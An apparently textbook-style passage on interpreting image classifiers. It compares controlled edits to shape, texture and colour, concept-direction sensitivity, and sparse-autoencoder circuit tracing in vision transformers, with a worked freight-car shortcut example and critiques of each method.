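Controlled edits can show what a model has recognised, which a heatmap alone does not. An experimenter changes one property of an image, keeps the others as constant as possible, and records the effect on the model's answer.

Burgert and colleagues used this approach on 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly broke up the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid also broke up smaller parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail while preserving strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

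| | Outline disrupted | Small parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when the edits disrupted small parts than when they reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

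These results are good evidence that local arrangement matters to the older network, but the comparison with texture is less fair than it looks. The researchers measured that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended heavily on texture could have relied on the texture that remained. Stronger smoothing would have removed more texture but also damaged the shapes.

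Edits can also add features that the original image lacked. Shuffling creates straight edges where unrelated pieces meet, and a network may fail because of those edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a network could look less dependent on a property because it was trained on similarly edited images, as some training methods do. Experimenters can reduce the problem by using several edits that target the same property.

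The same edits gave different results in other fields. ResNet-50 networks for satellite images depended more on texture, while those for several kinds of medical image lost much of their accuracy in greyscale. That loss shows that a network uses colour, but researchers need medical knowledge and images from other laboratories to tell whether the colour is a sign of disease or a product of one laboratory's staining process.

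A reliable saliency map can still suggest where to start testing what the model has recognised. If the map highlights the side of a wagon, the experimenter can paint over the graffiti, repaint the panels or remove the doors.

### Explanations that name a concept

Edits require the experimenter to think of a property that can be changed. Concept-based methods instead look for human concepts in a model's internal activity. In a common version, a researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with pictures that do not. A simple classifier then finds the direction v in the model's activations that separates the two sets. The researcher measures whether moving the activations a, in that direction would raise the class score:

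concept sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to a) · v

A positive value for "zebra" suggests that making the activations more stripe-like would raise the score. Unlike a heatmap, this explanation includes a named property.

The name given to a direction can be wrong, though. If most of the striped pictures also show grass, the "stripes" direction may partly represent grass. The method also tests only concepts the researcher thought to include, which may help explain why the concept-based methods in the study by Adebayo and colleagues did not reveal unknown shortcuts. Newer methods search for concepts without a list, but people still have to interpret what they find.

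### Tracing features inside a vision transformer

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) started from the same limitation, that input maps show only "where" a model focuses and not "what" it learns. They searched for concepts throughout three kinds of vision transformer.

Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things. To separate them, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each token as a combination of a few features taken from a large set. If x is the token's list of numbers, the autoencoder computes:

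z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts E, D and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Each position in z is a feature, and its value indicates how strongly that feature is present in the token.

Kim and colleagues named about 6,600 features by looking at the images and patches that activated them most. Early layers mostly contained simple features such as colours and lines, while later layers contained more object parts and whole objects. They then estimated how features in one layer affect the class score through features in the next. The importance of a link from feature u to feature d is:

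(effect of d on the score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − usual value of u)

If each unit of d adds 2 to the score, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and u is 3 above its usual value, the link from u to d has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Following the most important links backwards produces a diagram of the computation, called a circuit. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for green, added features for round shapes in the middle layers, and ended with a feature specific to Granny Smiths.

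They also applied the method to the freight car problem. In the circuit for one photograph, features for graffiti, containers and wheels all fed into the "freight car" feature. A heatmap of the freight car's side could not have separated these contributions.

The researchers tested the finding by switching off the shortcut features they had identified in seven ImageNet classes. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. The model's score for telling real examples of a class from pictures showing only the shortcut rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, which analyses all the training images in a class, reached 0.917.

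This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label for a feature, because removing the feature had the predicted effect on images outside the original example. But Kim and colleagues chose classes with known shortcuts and photographs that contained those shortcuts, so the experiment doesn't show that someone with no prior suspicion would find the graffiti feature or recognise it as a problem.

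The circuits are also simplified. On a standard ViT, the selected features preserved 94.1% of the class score on average across circuits of different sizes, compared with 30.2% for randomly selected features. But switching off the selected features in one layer reduced the activity of those selected in later layers by only 54.5% on average, so much of that activity came from elsewhere. The method also averages each feature over all the tokens, which discards its location, and captures the effects of attention only indirectly.

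The feature names also depend on human judgement. Sixteen non-specialists found the autoencoders' features easier to interpret than single neurons, but such ratings measure plausibility. A feature named "graffiti" might respond to any bright lettering, including a railway company's logo. A researcher could check this by showing the model wagons with logos, wagons with graffiti and plain wagons, and comparing the feature's activity and the "freight car" score across the three.
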